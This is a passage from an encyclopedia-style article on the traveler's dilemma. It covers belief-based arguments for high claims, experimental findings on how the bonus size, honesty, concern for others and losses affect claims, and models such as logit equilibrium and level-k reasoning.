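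Suppose Lucy thinks that Pete will claim 100 with probability *q* and otherwise 2. If she claims 2, she earns $4 in the first case and $2 in the second, an average of 2 + 2*q*. If she claims 99, she earns $101 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of 101*q*. Claiming 99 is better when *q* is above 2/99, or about 2 percent. If *q* is 10 percent, she can expect $2.20 from claiming 2 and $10.10 from claiming 99.

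She doesn't need to expect anything as high as 100. If she thinks that Pete will claim either 2 or some number no lower than *h*, she can claim *h* − 1 and collect *h* + 1 whenever he goes high. This beats claiming 2 when the chance of his going high exceeds 2/(*h* − 1):

| Pete's lowest claim if he goes high | Lucy's alternative to 2 | Chance of his going high at which it becomes better |
|---|---|---|
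| 100 | 99 | 2.0% |
| 90 | 89 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 49 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 9 | 22.2% |

If a traveler has no idea what the other will claim and treats every number from 2 to 100 as equally likely, her best claims are 96 and 97. Each earns her about $49 on average, while a claim of 2 earns her just under $4.

Suppose instead that she is sure Pete is rational, but sees a 3 percent chance that he thinks there is a 3 percent chance of her claiming 100. If he does think that, he will claim 99, so she does better with 98 than with 2, even if she is certain that he would otherwise claim 2. A small doubt far up the chain of beliefs about beliefs has much the same effect as a small doubt about Pete's rationality.

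The doubt needed to justify a high claim grows with *p*. If Pete claims either 2 or 100, claiming 99 beats claiming 2 once the chance of 100 exceeds *p*/(97 + *p*). With *p* = 80, this is about 45 percent. The size of *p* therefore matters a great deal to a player who is unsure of the opponent, although it is irrelevant under common knowledge of rationality as long as it is above 1.

### What players must know to be in equilibrium

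In a 2007 letter that appears in Scientific American's *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory*, Adam Brandenburger replied to Basu that rational players need not reach a Nash equilibrium, so high claims conflict with Nash equilibrium but not with game theory. Rationality alone does remove only the claim of 100 when *p* = 2. But Basu's puzzle concerned players whose rationality is common knowledge, and for them the removals continue down to 2 even if we don't assume Nash equilibrium. Brandenburger's reply therefore applies to play against a stranger but doesn't resolve the puzzle about ruthless players.

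His letter draws on theorems from *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995). Aumann and Brandenburger begin by observing that if each player is rational and knows what the others will do, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each choice is a best response to the others' actual choices.

Their main results concern players who don't know what the others will do. Each instead has a conjecture, which gives a probability to every action open to the others. For two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know three things:

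- the payoffs of both players;
- that both are rational;
- each other's conjectures.

Here, to "know" something means to give it probability 1. Pete knows Lucy's payoffs, what she expects of him, and that she is rational, so any claim he thinks she might make must be a best response to what she expects. The same goes for any claim she thinks he might make. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other, so together they form a Nash equilibrium. The only equilibrium of the traveler's dilemma is for both to claim 2, so each is certain the other will claim 2.

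Suppose instead that Lucy is sure Pete will write 98, and he is sure she will write 97. She writes 97, which is her best response to 98. But Pete's best response to 97 is 96, so two rational players can hold these beliefs only if Lucy doesn't know what Pete expects or doesn't know that he is rational.

This result does not require any common knowledge, although many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had written that equilibrium depends on it. Extending it to three or more players requires that the players' conjectures be common knowledge and that any differences in their probabilities come only from differences in their information. In every case the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can reach an equilibrium by accident.

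Lucy would need some way to find out what Pete expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger imagine a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her, though they say they don't want to make too much of this story. Two travelers who have never met have no comparable information. They could reach 2 through 97 layers of certainty about each other's rationality, or through exact knowledge of each other's expectations, but it is hard to see how they would get either.

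### Experts against experts

Moro and colleagues observe that the existing explanations of high claims all weaken the assumption that players believe their opponents are rational. They find this reasonable for ordinary players but not for game theorists who know they are facing other game theorists. These players can all work out the argument for claiming 2, and Moro and colleagues want a positive reason for rejecting it.

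They base this on a new kind of dominance. An outcome is strongly Pareto-dominated if some other outcome pays both players more. They call a strategy "derivatively dominated" if it leads to such an outcome whatever the opponent does. A claim of 2 is derivatively dominated because it yields either $2 each or $4 for the player who makes it and nothing for the other, and both would earn more at (100, 100). They argue that even a selfish player should avoid such strategies, since both players want to escape these outcomes and could in principle reach an implicit agreement to do so.

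Moro and colleagues find that every claim from 2 to 97 is derivatively dominated. So is 98, because it can earn at most $100, with $96 for the other player, while the pair of 99 and 100 pays $101 and $97. The usual rounds of elimination remove every claim from 3 to 100. Together, the two tests rule out every claim, and Moro and colleagues accept that the game has no rational choice for players who want as high a payoff as possible.

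They then propose that players turn to more modest goals. A player who can't find a rational way to maximize their payoff may simply try to get a high one, and here they adopt Basu's vague categories. When *p* is too large for that, the player may settle for a guaranteed positive payoff. When claims can range from 80 to 200 and *p* = 80, only a claim of 80 guarantees one.

This ordering of goals fits what people do, but derivative dominance is a weak reason for a selfish player to reject 2. Lucy can't choose (100, 100), because she controls only her own number. If she is certain that Pete will claim 2, she can get either $2 or nothing, and it doesn't help her that other outcomes would have paid them both more. Moro and colleagues concede that players choose strategies, not outcomes, but each player would still gain by breaking an implicit agreement to claim 100.

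They also dismiss uncertainty about the opponent too quickly. An expert who faces other experts knows that they can follow the argument but can't be sure that they will act on it. At *p* = 2, an expert who sees more than about a 2 percent chance that the opponent will claim near 100 has a selfish reason to claim a high amount. The game theorists in the experiment had some reason to expect high claims, since their invitation included Basu's 1994 paper.

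### Returns-based beliefs

Velu and Iyer (2008), in *The Rationality of Irrationality for Managers*, by contrast, specify what a player might believe about an uncertain opponent. They argue that people's past experience disposes them to cooperate, so a player should allow for every claim, including those that the removals eliminate. They give each claim a probability proportional to its average earnings.

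With claims from 80 to 200, the calculation starts from an opponent who is equally likely to make any of the 121 claims. It finds the average return of each claim against this opponent, then scales the returns to add up to 1 and uses them as the new probabilities. After four or five repetitions, the probabilities settle into a stable set of beliefs, and the player makes the claim that earns the most against them. The middle column below gives the resulting claims. The last column gives the best claims against an opponent who picks at random, which are 200 − 2*p* and the number above it as long as these stay above the floor.

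| *p* | Velu and Iyer's claim | Best claim against a random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 190 | 190 or 191 |
| 10 | 180 | 180 or 181 |
| 20 | 160 | 160 or 161 |
| 25 | 149 | 150 or 151 |
| 50 | 86 | 100 or 101 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |

The claims fall as *p* rises, as they do in experiments. But the values in the last column fall in much the same way, so the elaborate part of the theory adds little except at *p* = 50. After the first round of the calculation at *p* = 5, the beliefs are still fairly flat, with a probability of 0.93 percent for a claim of 200 and 0.59 percent for a claim of 80. When *p* is small, a high claim is the best response to almost any belief that spreads its probability widely.

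The fit is also uneven. Velu and Iyer compare their predictions with the results of Capra and colleagues, whose subjects played repeatedly. At *p* = 50 and *p* = 80, first claims averaged about 130 and 120, well above the predicted 86 and 80. Claims in the last few rounds averaged 85 and 81, much closer to the predictions, but the theory is meant for people who play once and have had no chance to learn.

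The theory has a more basic limitation as a defence of high claims, which is that Lucy maximises her earnings but believes that Pete doesn't. At *p* = 5 she claims 190 because she expects him to spread his claims over the whole range and sometimes to write 200, which no rational player would do. If she thought he reasoned as she does, she would expect him to claim 190 and would write 189.

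## What people claim in experiments

Once *p* exceeds the step between claims, the equilibrium stays at the floor however large *p* becomes. But experiments have repeatedly found that people claim near the ceiling when *p* is small compared with the range, and near the floor when it is large. It is much less clear why people claim so much when *p* is small. Researchers have considered poor reasoning, honesty, concern for the other player and attitudes to risk as explanations.

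### The size of the bonus and penalty

In the 1999 experiment at the University of Virginia, Capra and colleagues let students claim from 80 to 200 cents. The students played ten rounds at one value of *p* and met a randomly chosen partner each time, so they could learn how people in general claimed but had little chance to build up trust with anyone in particular. They received $6 for taking part and kept whatever they won. These were the average claims in the last three rounds:

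| *p* (cents) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim (cents) | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |

The students responded to *p* before they had any experience of the game. The first-round averages that Basu reports in Scientific American are about 180 at *p* = 5 and about 120 at *p* = 80. The gap widened in later rounds. A graph in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* (Holt 2005), a draft textbook by one of the experimenters, shows claims at the two largest values of *p* falling towards 80, while claims at the two smallest values start about a dollar above the equilibrium and rise further.

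The averages for 20 and 25 are in the wrong order, but this probably means little. Each session had only about 10 to 12 people, who played one another repeatedly, so a few stubborn players could shift the group's average. The difference between the two ends of the table is far too large to explain this way.

To remove the chance to learn, Goeree and Holt had 50 people play just once at *p* = 5 and once at *p* = 180, with claims from 180 to 300 cents. At *p* = 5, about 80 percent claimed the ceiling, and the average claim was 280. At *p* = 180, about 80 percent claimed the floor, and the average was 201. Since the same people made both choices, the difference can't come from one group being kinder or cleverer. It is also hard to explain the difference by an inability to follow the argument for the floor, because that argument is the same at both values.

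However, people can make the lowest claim without following the equilibrium argument. In *Traveler's dilemma*, Umbhauer (2019) had 218 students at the University of Strasbourg play in class with Basu's range of 2 to 100, first with *p* = 5 and then with *p* = 35, and explain their claims in writing. The average claim fell from 78 to 41, and the share of students who claimed 2 rose from under 3 percent to 10 percent. Those who claimed 2 at *p* = 35 said it was the cautious choice, since it is the only claim that can never leave a player in debt. They did not mention that when both players claim 2, neither can gain by changing only their own claim.

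At *p* = 5, 29 percent of Umbhauer's students claimed the maximum of 100. At *p* = 35, the students had a reason to claim less than 100 but no clear lower amount to choose, and no more than 12 percent of them made any one claim. The most popular claim was 50, which some students defended as the middle of the range. Nearly 10 percent chose 35, apparently because they had no better idea, and some of them wrongly believed that claiming 35 could not lose them money.

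The same pattern appears in a market game that Capra and colleagues published in 2002, which Holt also describes. Two sellers set prices, and the one with the lower price sells more because some buyers know both prices. The other seller must match the lower price to sell anything. In the only equilibrium, both charge no more than the product costs them, no matter how few buyers know both prices. In the experiment, however, the share of these informed buyers strongly affected prices.

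### What players learn from round to round

Experience lowers claims when *p* is large and raises them slightly when it is small. For example, in a class that Holt ran at Virginia, ten teams of two students claimed from 80 to 200 cents with *p* = 10. Their average claim was 137 in the first round and 146 in the tenth, when individual claims still ranged from 110 to 200.

One team opened with the equilibrium claim of 80, while its opponent claimed 195. The team earned 90 cents but could have earned more than two dollars. It raised its claim to 98 in the next round and to 130 by the fourth. Based on the claims Holt lists, it earned 394 cents over the first four rounds, though he gives 409. It would have earned 360 cents by claiming 80 every time and 489 by claiming 200 every time. The highest-earning team in the class claimed 177 on average.

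When Holt's class played ten more rounds with *p* = 50, claims fell to 80 after the first several rounds.

A simple example shows why the same group could go in both directions. Suppose that the other players' claims are spread evenly over 110, 130, 150, 170 and 190 cents. A player can then expect these average earnings:

| Player's claim | Average at *p* = 10 | Average at *p* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
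| 109 | 119.0 | 159.0 |
| 129 | 131.2 | 155.2 |
| 149 | 139.4 | 147.4 |
| 169 | 143.6 | 135.6 |
| 189 | 143.8 | 119.8 |

At *p* = 10, being undercut costs little, and the best of these claims is the one just below the highest opponent's claim. At *p* = 50, the best is the one just below the lowest opponent's claim. If several players discover this, the lowest claim in the group drops, and the others have to claim even less to undercut it.

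The example depends on the claims being spread out. If all the others claimed 150, the best reply would be 149 at either value of *p*. Holt suspects that claims in his own class might have started to fall if they had been close together, but the students had met different opponents and drawn different lessons, so their claims stayed scattered. The logit equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always, builds on this kind of variation.

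People who know economics can still claim too little. Holt put a version of the game on his website, where visitors play five rounds at *p* = 10 against claims recorded from a class of law students. Most of those claims were high, around 180. A Nobel laureate in economics kept his claims near 130 and earned about 25 percent less than the law student who had faced the same opponents.

### Whose penalty matters

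When an experimenter raises *p*, Lucy has more to lose if Pete undercuts her, and she also has a reason to expect a lower claim from him, since he is in the same position. Becchetti, Basu and Stanca (2011), in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, separated these two effects by letting the two players have different values of *p*. Each player's *p* could be low or high, which gives four combinations. The floor remains the only equilibrium as long as both values exceed the step between claims.

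Players' claims depended mainly on their own *p*. Raising it alone lowered their claims as much as raising both players' *p* did. Raising the other player's *p* lowered claims only when the player's own *p* was low.

This suggests that people attend mainly to what they stand to win or lose, and less to how the other player's incentives will affect that player's claim. The evidence isn't quite as strong as it looks, because players with a high *p* may already have been claiming so little that they had no room to respond to the other player's *p*. But Becchetti and colleagues also asked players what claims they expected. When the two players' values of *p* differed, these expectations did not fit the claims people made, although equilibrium requires that they do.

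Players also described very different strategies, and Becchetti and colleagues found that risk aversion largely explained how claims changed between combinations. This makes sense if people see a high claim as a gamble in which they lose their own *p* if it fails.

### Do people fail to see the argument?

Many players find the game confusing. In *Truth, Honesty, and Strategic Interactions*, Bernabe, Hossain and Yu (2021) showed 212 people in Toronto a video of the rules and asked them to work out three payoffs. Only 31 percent got all three right. The experimenters explained the answers before play began, but people who had just had trouble working out single payoffs were unlikely to carry out dozens of rounds of elimination.

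The experts whom Becker and colleagues recruited had no such difficulty. Fifty-one members of the Game Theory Society entered a strategy for Basu's original game, and each entry played all of the other 50. The organisers drew one entrant at random and paid that person $20 times his or her average payoff. Entrants could submit a mixed strategy, but 45 of them submitted a single claim:

| Claim | Number of entrants |
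|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 to 94 | 9 |
| 95 to 99 | 23 |
| 100 | 10 |

A claim of 97 earned the most, about $85 a game, and a claim of 2 earned the least, according to *Real-life strategies*, a University of Groningen web page on the experiment. An entrant who claimed 2 earned $4 against almost everyone and $2 against each of the two others who claimed 2, for an average of $3.92 a game. The organisers drew an entrant who had averaged $85 and paid them $1,700.

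So failing to see the argument for 2 does not fully explain high claims. The stakes were not trivial either. Even with a one in 51 chance of being paid, an entrant who claimed 97 instead of 2 raised their expected prize by about $32.

Most of the experts were right to claim high, given what the others did, but it is less clear that they were all trying to earn as much as possible. Becker and colleagues also offered a prize for accurately forecasting the average strategy, and 47 entrants gave a forecast. *Real-life strategies* reports that 17 of them entered a strategy that matched their own forecast. If the match was exact, nearly all of these 17 could have expected to earn more with a different strategy, given their forecast, because only a claim of 2 is a best response to itself and very few entrants forecast that.

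An extra dollar a game added only about 39 cents to an entrant's expected prize, so an expert who liked the idea of claiming 100 gave up little money by doing so.

Becker and colleagues explain the other high claims by supposing that some players will claim 100 whatever the others do, and that the rest know this but can't tell who those players are. A selfish player should then choose at random among the numbers from 94 to 99. *Real-life strategies* counts 27 entries that roughly fit this description, out of the 38 that remain after removing claims of 2 and 100. The model is a sensible account of those 27, but it assumes the claims of 100 without explaining them. Those claims most need explaining, because without them the selfish players would claim 2.

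Ariel Rubinstein thinks many people who claim the ceiling do so by instinct. About 2,500 people from seven countries answered his web survey between 2002 and 2004. Basu reports in Scientific American that, with *p* = 5, 55 percent claimed the ceiling of 300 imaginary dollars and fewer than one in seven claimed the floor of 180. The results were similar in every country.

Rubinstein grouped the claims and guessed at the thinking behind each group. He took 300 to be a spontaneous emotional response, 295 to 299 to be the result of strategic reasoning, and 181 to 294 to be more or less random. People who claimed 180 might have worked out the answer or already known it. Those who claimed 295 to 299 took 96 seconds on average to decide, while those who claimed 300 or anything from 181 to 294 took about 70.

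The response times are consistent with his guess but don't prove it. Someone who thinks of 299 and immediately dismisses it as petty may answer as quickly as someone who never thinks of it. Also, 70 seconds is rather long for a pure reflex, even allowing for time spent reading the rules.

Comparing Rubinstein's survey, in which no money was at stake, with Goeree and Holt's experiment gives no sign that real money lowers claims. Both used the same range and the same *p*, but Goeree and Holt paid in real cents. About 80 percent of their players claimed the maximum, compared with 55 percent of Rubinstein's. The comparison is rough because the two groups of people were different.

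### Honest claims

The airline manager in Basu's story wants to find out what the antiques cost, but experimenters rarely tell players a price. If people care about honesty, telling them the price should affect their claims.

Umbhauer had her 218 students play both games again after telling them that each traveler's luggage was worth 70. At *p* = 5, the average claim fell from 78 to 72, and 59 percent of the students claimed between 60 and 70. At *p* = 35, the average rose from 41 to 47, and the claims formed two clusters, with about 20 percent of students claiming 69 or 70 and about 27 percent claiming 34 or 35.

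A student who claims 35 and undercuts the other traveler receives 70, the claim plus the bonus *p*. Many students seem to have been trying to get back what they had lost, and they chose their claim based on whether they expected to receive *p*. Some expected others to claim 35, so they claimed 34.

Umbhauer also tested her students' honesty in a simpler setting, where the airline would pay each of them whatever they asked for, up to 100. When the luggage was worth 70, only 21 percent asked for 70 or less. When it was worth 20, only 16 percent asked for 20 or less. The median request was 100 in both cases. She concludes that most of the students did not value honesty for its own sake. In her view, the price mattered because it gave them a number to converge on.

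Bernabe and colleagues reach a different conclusion. Their 212 players made claims from 20 to 100 with *p* = 5, once without a price and then with prices of 25, 40, 60, 75 and 95 in random order. They saw no results until all the sessions were over. On average, claims rose by 73 cents for each extra dollar of price. About 40 percent of the claims were at the price or up to 5 above it, and about 10 percent were 1 to 5 below it, as expected from players trying to undercut an honest opponent.

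The results so far could also reflect convergence. To rule that out, another 213 people played a game with the reward reversed. If the two claims differed, the player with the higher claim received their own claim plus 5, and the other player received theirs minus 5. Claiming 100 is strictly dominant in this game, so a selfish player has no reason to consider the price or guess the other player's claim.

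When no price was given, 61 percent claimed 100. At each price from 25 to 75, only 30 to 40 percent did. About 24 percent of players claimed the price, or at most 5 more, in at least four of the five rounds with a price. Beliefs about the other player can't explain this, so Bernabe and colleagues attribute it to a preference for honesty.

The two studies found similar results but describe them differently. About a fifth of Umbhauer's students and a quarter of the Toronto players stayed close to the truth when they could have gained by lying. Bernabe and colleagues emphasise this minority, while Umbhauer emphasises the rest. The Toronto design may have slightly encouraged honesty, because players who see five different prices in a row may suspect that the experimenters want them to respond to the price.

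Neither study supports honesty as an explanation of the usual results. Players in the usual experiments have no price to report, and when Umbhauer gave her students one at *p* = 5, their claims fell. The Toronto players' instructions told them to expect prices in some rounds, and this alone may have lowered their claims. In the round without a price, they claimed 61 on average, well below the 78 that Umbhauer's students claimed at the same *p*. More than 30 percent of the Toronto players claimed 50 or 60, perhaps as a guess at what the souvenir would cost.

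A known price increases players' earnings. In Toronto, average earnings rose from 45 to 55 when there was a price, although claims were only about 4 higher. The average gap between two partners' claims fell from 29 to 19, and closer claims raise earnings because the pair always receives twice the lower claim.

### Concern for the other traveler

Basu's suggestion that people don't want to let down a fellow traveler could mean several things, with different consequences. If Lucy cares about the total that she and Pete receive, the game's selfishness level is how much weight she would have to give that total before she refused to undercut a tie. At *p* = 10, she would have to value the total four and a half times as much as her own money.

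Suppose instead that Lucy cares about whichever of them ends up with less. Undercutting a tie leaves Pete *p* + 1 worse off, so she will refuse if she gives the poorer player's payoff at least (*p* − 1)/(*p* + 1) times the weight she gives her own. This minimum weight is 1/3 at *p* = 2 and 9/11 at *p* = 10. It is always below 1, so if she weights the two payoffs equally, she will not undercut a tie, however large *p* is.

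Baader and Vostroknutov (2017), in *Interaction of Reasoning Ability and Distributional Preferences in a Social Dilemma*, looked for both kinds of concern. They recruited 118 students at Maastricht University, 54 from economics and business and 64 from other subjects. The students played the traveler's dilemma once, with *p* = 10 and claims from 10 to 100 tokens, worth 10 cents each. They then chose nine times among ways of dividing money between three people, which showed whether they favoured the largest total or the largest amount for the poorest person.

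Students who favoured the poorest person were more likely to claim 100. They made up 36 percent of those who claimed 100 and 16 percent of those who claimed less. Students who favoured the largest total made up 14 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second. Baader and Vostroknutov estimate that a student who favoured the poorest person in all nine choices was 55 percentage points more likely to claim 100 than one who never did.

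This is the best evidence that concern for others leads some people to claim the ceiling, and the concern is of the kind one would expect from the arithmetic. It still leaves a lot unexplained. Half of the students who claimed 100 showed no consistent preference of either kind. Baader and Vostroknutov also construct an equilibrium in which people who care about the poorer player claim 100 and the others claim a little less. The least demanding version they could find requires 52 percent of players to care about the poorer player, with a weight of 0.92, but only 25 percent of their students consistently favoured the poorest person at all.

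The claims below 100 do not fit that equilibrium well either. It predicts claims from 87 to 99, but among students who claimed less than 100, those in economics averaged 60 and the others averaged 43.

Concern for others also does not easily explain the effect of *p*. If Lucy cares enough about the poorer player never to undercut a tie, every tie is an equilibrium between her and someone like her, whether *p* is 5 or 80. Something else must lower their claims when *p* is large, and the obvious candidate is fear that the other player does not share their concern.

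### Gains, losses and mistakes

If a high claim is a gamble, people should claim more when they are more willing to take risks. Psychologists have often found that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Ispano and Schwardmann (2017), in *Cooperating Over Losses and Competing Over Gains*, used this finding to test the prediction at the Toulouse School of Economics.

Some students claimed from 3 to 8 euros, with *p* = 3. Others received 11 euros in cash at the start and then claimed from −8 to −3, paying back whatever they lost. Counting the 11 euros, the two games have identical payoffs. For example, if one player claims the ceiling and the other undercuts by 10 cents, the first leaves with 4.90 euros and the second with 10.90 in both games.

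In the first experiment, 66 students played five rounds, each with a new partner. Students who stood to gain mostly made the lowest allowed claim. Those who stood to lose claimed more in every round. In the fifth round, the average claims, counting the 11 euros, were 3.51 for gains and 4.96 for losses. A second experiment, with 78 students and ten rounds, found a smaller difference, which disappeared by the end as both groups settled on the lowest claim.

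The second experiment also included separate tests of three possible causes:

- **Risk.** Students facing losses were more willing to choose the riskier of two lotteries.
- **Mistakes.** They did worse in a quiz about the game, with 4.2 answers right out of 8, compared with 5.9 for students facing gains.
- **Generosity.** They were no more generous when they divided 8 euros, or a loss of 8 euros, with a stranger.

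Students who took more risks and those who did badly in the quiz tended to claim more in the traveler's dilemma, although the link with risk was weaker. Generous students did not claim more than others.

In another, more direct test of generosity, the students played against a computer that chose its claims at random. In one case nobody received the computer's earnings, and in the other they went to a fellow student. A kind player should claim more in the second case, because a higher claim can only help the recipient. Students instead claimed about 20 cents less. Ispano and Schwardmann also cite work by Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues, whose players did not mention concern for others when they explained their claims.

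This seems to contradict the results from Maastricht, but a kind player had to risk more in Toulouse. There, *p* was 60 percent of the distance from floor to ceiling, compared with 11 percent in Maastricht. People may act on their concern for a stranger only when they risk little by doing so. The tests also measured different things, since a student can be unwilling to split 8 euros evenly and still dislike leaving someone else with the least.

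When Ispano and Schwardmann reduced *p* to half a euro, claims rose in both versions, as one would expect, but students facing losses now claimed slightly less than those facing gains. Lower risk aversion explains why losses raised claims at the larger *p*, but not this reversal. So the prospect of a loss does not simply make people more cooperative.

Mistakes can account for the reversal if losses make people more prone to them. Losses should then raise claims when *p* = 3, because the sensible claim is at or near the minimum and a confused player can only miss it by claiming too much. They should lower claims when *p* is half a euro, because the sensible claim is near the maximum and a confused player will usually miss it by claiming too little.

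The Maastricht students fit this account too. Baader and Vostroknutov had them play a game called Race to 15, in which two players take turns to move a marker one, two or three spaces, and whoever reaches 15 wins. A player who lands on 3, 7 or 11 can always win from there, whatever the other does, so the game tests whether people can reason backwards without testing what they believe about others. Among the economics students, those who made more errors than the median were about 25 percentage points less likely to claim 100 in the traveler's dilemma. (Among the other students, errors made no significant difference to this.)

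In Toulouse, where *p* was large and low claims paid better, weaker reasoners claimed more. This fits the usual explanation that people claim high because they can't reason their way down to the lowest claim. In Maastricht, so many people claimed 100 that high claims paid well, and the weaker reasoners among the economists were less likely to make the highest claim. In both places, reasoning well seems to have meant working out what the other participants were likely to do.

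## Noisy choice, limited reasoning and evolution

A Nash equilibrium depends on which claim pays more, not how much more, so it can't explain why people claim less when *p* is larger. Several theories explain this better by taking the size of the gain into account. In some, players choose imperfectly, in others they reason only a few steps ahead, and in the evolutionary models they need not reason at all.

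### Logit equilibrium

In a **logit equilibrium**, players sometimes make claims that aren't their best, but the more money a claim would lose them, the less often they make it. It is the best-known kind of quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychologists who asked people which of two lights or sounds was stronger. People usually answered correctly when the difference was large and made more mistakes when it was small.

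Write π(*a*) for what claim *a* earns on average, given how often the opponent makes each claim. The probability that a player makes claim *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(*λ*π(*a*)) / Σ exp(*λ*π(*b*)),

where the sum runs over every claim *b* that the rules allow. The number *λ* is the precision. At *λ* = 0 payoffs have no influence, and every claim is equally likely. At *λ* = 1, with payoffs in dollars, a claim that earns a dollar more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. As *λ* grows without limit, mistakes disappear and the logit equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. Some economists use the error parameter 1/*λ* instead, which rises with the amount of noise.

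The formula describes how one player responds to the other. In equilibrium, the other player's claim frequencies must come from the same formula, so each player has correct beliefs about how often the other makes each claim, including by mistake.

Suppose that Lucy and Pete can claim only 2, 3 or 4 dollars, with *λ* = 1. If Lucy is sure that Pete will claim 2, claiming 3 or 4 costs her *p*. At *p* = 5 she makes this mistake about 1 percent of the time, and at *p* = 1.5 about 31 percent of the time. But Pete makes mistakes too, and his make hers cheaper. If he claims 3 and 4 about 15 percent of the time each, claiming 3 rather than 2 costs her an average of 96 cents instead of $1.50. She therefore claims 3 more often, which changes what is best for Pete, and so on until the frequencies settle:

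| | *p* = 1.5 | *p* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of 2 | 59% | 98.6% |
| Claims of 3 | 25% | 0.7% |
| Claims of 4 | 16% | 0.7% |
| Average claim | 2.57 | 2.02 |

Even at *p* = 1.5, the floor remains the most common claim, because players can gain little from high claims when the ceiling is 4. Mistakes can compound more over a longer range. Holt works through a version with 13 claims, from 80 to 200 cents in steps of 10, and an error parameter of 10. He starts with players who are certain that their opponents will claim 80. At *p* = 10, the noisy responses to that belief average 133. The responses to those responses average 166, and after two more rounds the average settles at 178. At *p* = 50, the average stays close to the floor.

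Holt's example makes high claims a little too easy. With steps of 10 and *p* = 10, undercutting only breaks even, so every tie is already a Nash equilibrium. Still, the same thing happens when players can claim any whole number of cents, and the reason is easiest to see by asking what a player gets by raising a claim from *x* to *x* + 1:

- a gain of 1 if the opponent claims more than *x* + 1;
- a loss of *p* if the opponent claims exactly *x*;
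- a loss of *p* − 1 if the opponent claims exactly *x* + 1;
- no change if the opponent claims less than *x*.

When mistakes spread the opponent's claims over many numbers, the opponent is unlikely to choose any particular one. If *p* is small, the two possible losses therefore have little effect on the expected payoff, and a player gains by raising the claim until it is close to the ceiling. If *p* is large, the losses outweigh the gain at almost every claim.

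### How well it fits the Virginia data

Capra and colleagues used the logit equilibrium to analyse their 1999 experiment. Holt gives the error parameter estimated from their data as 8.3 cents, with a standard error of 0.5. If players can claim any amount from 80 to 200 cents, this one value leads to the following averages:

| *p* (cents) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
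| Average claim in logit equilibrium | 183 | 174 | 149 | 133 | 95 | 88 |
| Students' final average compared with this | +12 | +12 | −30 | +5 | −10 | −7 |

People who guessed at random would average 140. At *p* = 5 the logit average is far above that, although the Nash equilibrium is far below it, so the mistakes change which claims earn other players the most, as well as adding noise around the equilibrium. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2002), in *The Logit Equilibrium*, apply the same reasoning to auctions, price competition and other games in which straying from the Nash equilibrium costs much more in one direction than in the other.

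The theory fits well for one with a single adjustable number. Its only large error is at *p* = 20, where the students' average was itself out of line with the neighbouring treatments. The smaller errors are more informative, because students claimed more than the theory predicts at the two smallest values of *p* and less at the two largest. This suggests that by the last rounds they were making fewer costly mistakes than a fixed error parameter allows.

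### Level-k reasoning

Logit equilibrium assumes that players make errors but know exactly how likely everyone else is to make each error, which is hard to believe in a game that people play once against a stranger. The theory of **level-k reasoning** drops the requirement that beliefs be correct. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and is usually assumed to pick at random. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level 0 and makes the best response to that, a level-2 player believes that everyone else is level 1 and makes the best response to that, and so on.

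In Basu's game, a level-1 player faces an opponent who is equally likely to claim any of the 99 numbers from 2 to 100. Consider again a move from *x* to *x* + 1. The opponent has 99 − *x* claims above *x* + 1, each of which makes the move worth a dollar. One claim, *x*, makes it cost *p*, and another, *x* + 1, makes it cost *p* − 1. The average change is therefore

(99 − *x* − *p* − (*p* − 1)) / 99 = (100 − 2*p* − *x*) / 99.

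This is positive when *x* is below 100 − 2*p* and zero when *x* equals 100 − 2*p*. The best claims are therefore 100 − 2*p* and 101 − 2*p*, provided these are not below the floor. At *p* = 2 they are 96 and 97.

If level-1 players choose 96 and 97 equally often, a level-2 player does best by claiming 95 or 96, either of which earns $97 on average. Level 3 then claims 94 or 95. Each level after the first lowers the claim by only about a dollar, so a player would need more than 90 levels to reach a claim of $2. Experiments find far fewer levels. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, report that people consistently appear to be at levels 0 to 3 in a simpler game. In that game, each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20, receives it, and gets 20 more for asking for exactly one less than the other player.

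Level 1 to 3 reasoning gives claims from 94 to 97 in Basu's game, which is consistent with many of the game theorists' entries. The most profitable claim against those entries is 97, the same claim that iterated regret minimisation gives.

Level-k reasoning also accounts for the effect of *p*, but only through level 1, whose claim drops by two for each unit added to *p* until it reaches the floor. Each later level claims about one unit less than the level before it, however large *p* is, unless the players are already at the floor. The explanation therefore depends on what level-0 players do. As *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* points out, if they claim the ceiling of 100 instead of picking at random, level 1 claims 99. This holds for any *p* above 1, so with this starting point level-k reasoning no longer explains the effect of *p*.

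One chapter of *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), written with David Freeman, examines this starting point experimentally. Each player played many versions of the traveler's dilemma, with different floors, ceilings and values of *p*, without seeing any results along the way. Players differed in how far they reasoned, which counts against any account that assumes everyone reasons at the same level.

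The level-k quantal response model combines limited reasoning with noisy choice. As *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) defines it, a player at each level responds noisily to players one level below and expects them to respond noisily too.

### Noisy introspection

Goeree and Holt's *A Model of Noisy Introspection* is also meant for games that people play only once. Lucy makes a noisy response to what she expects of Pete. She expects Pete to make a noisy response to what he expects of her, and so on. The noise increases with each layer because she is less sure how Pete reasons than how she does, and less sure still how he thinks she reasons. After enough layers, the noise is so great that every claim looks about equally likely, so the model doesn't need to assume a starting point for the chain.

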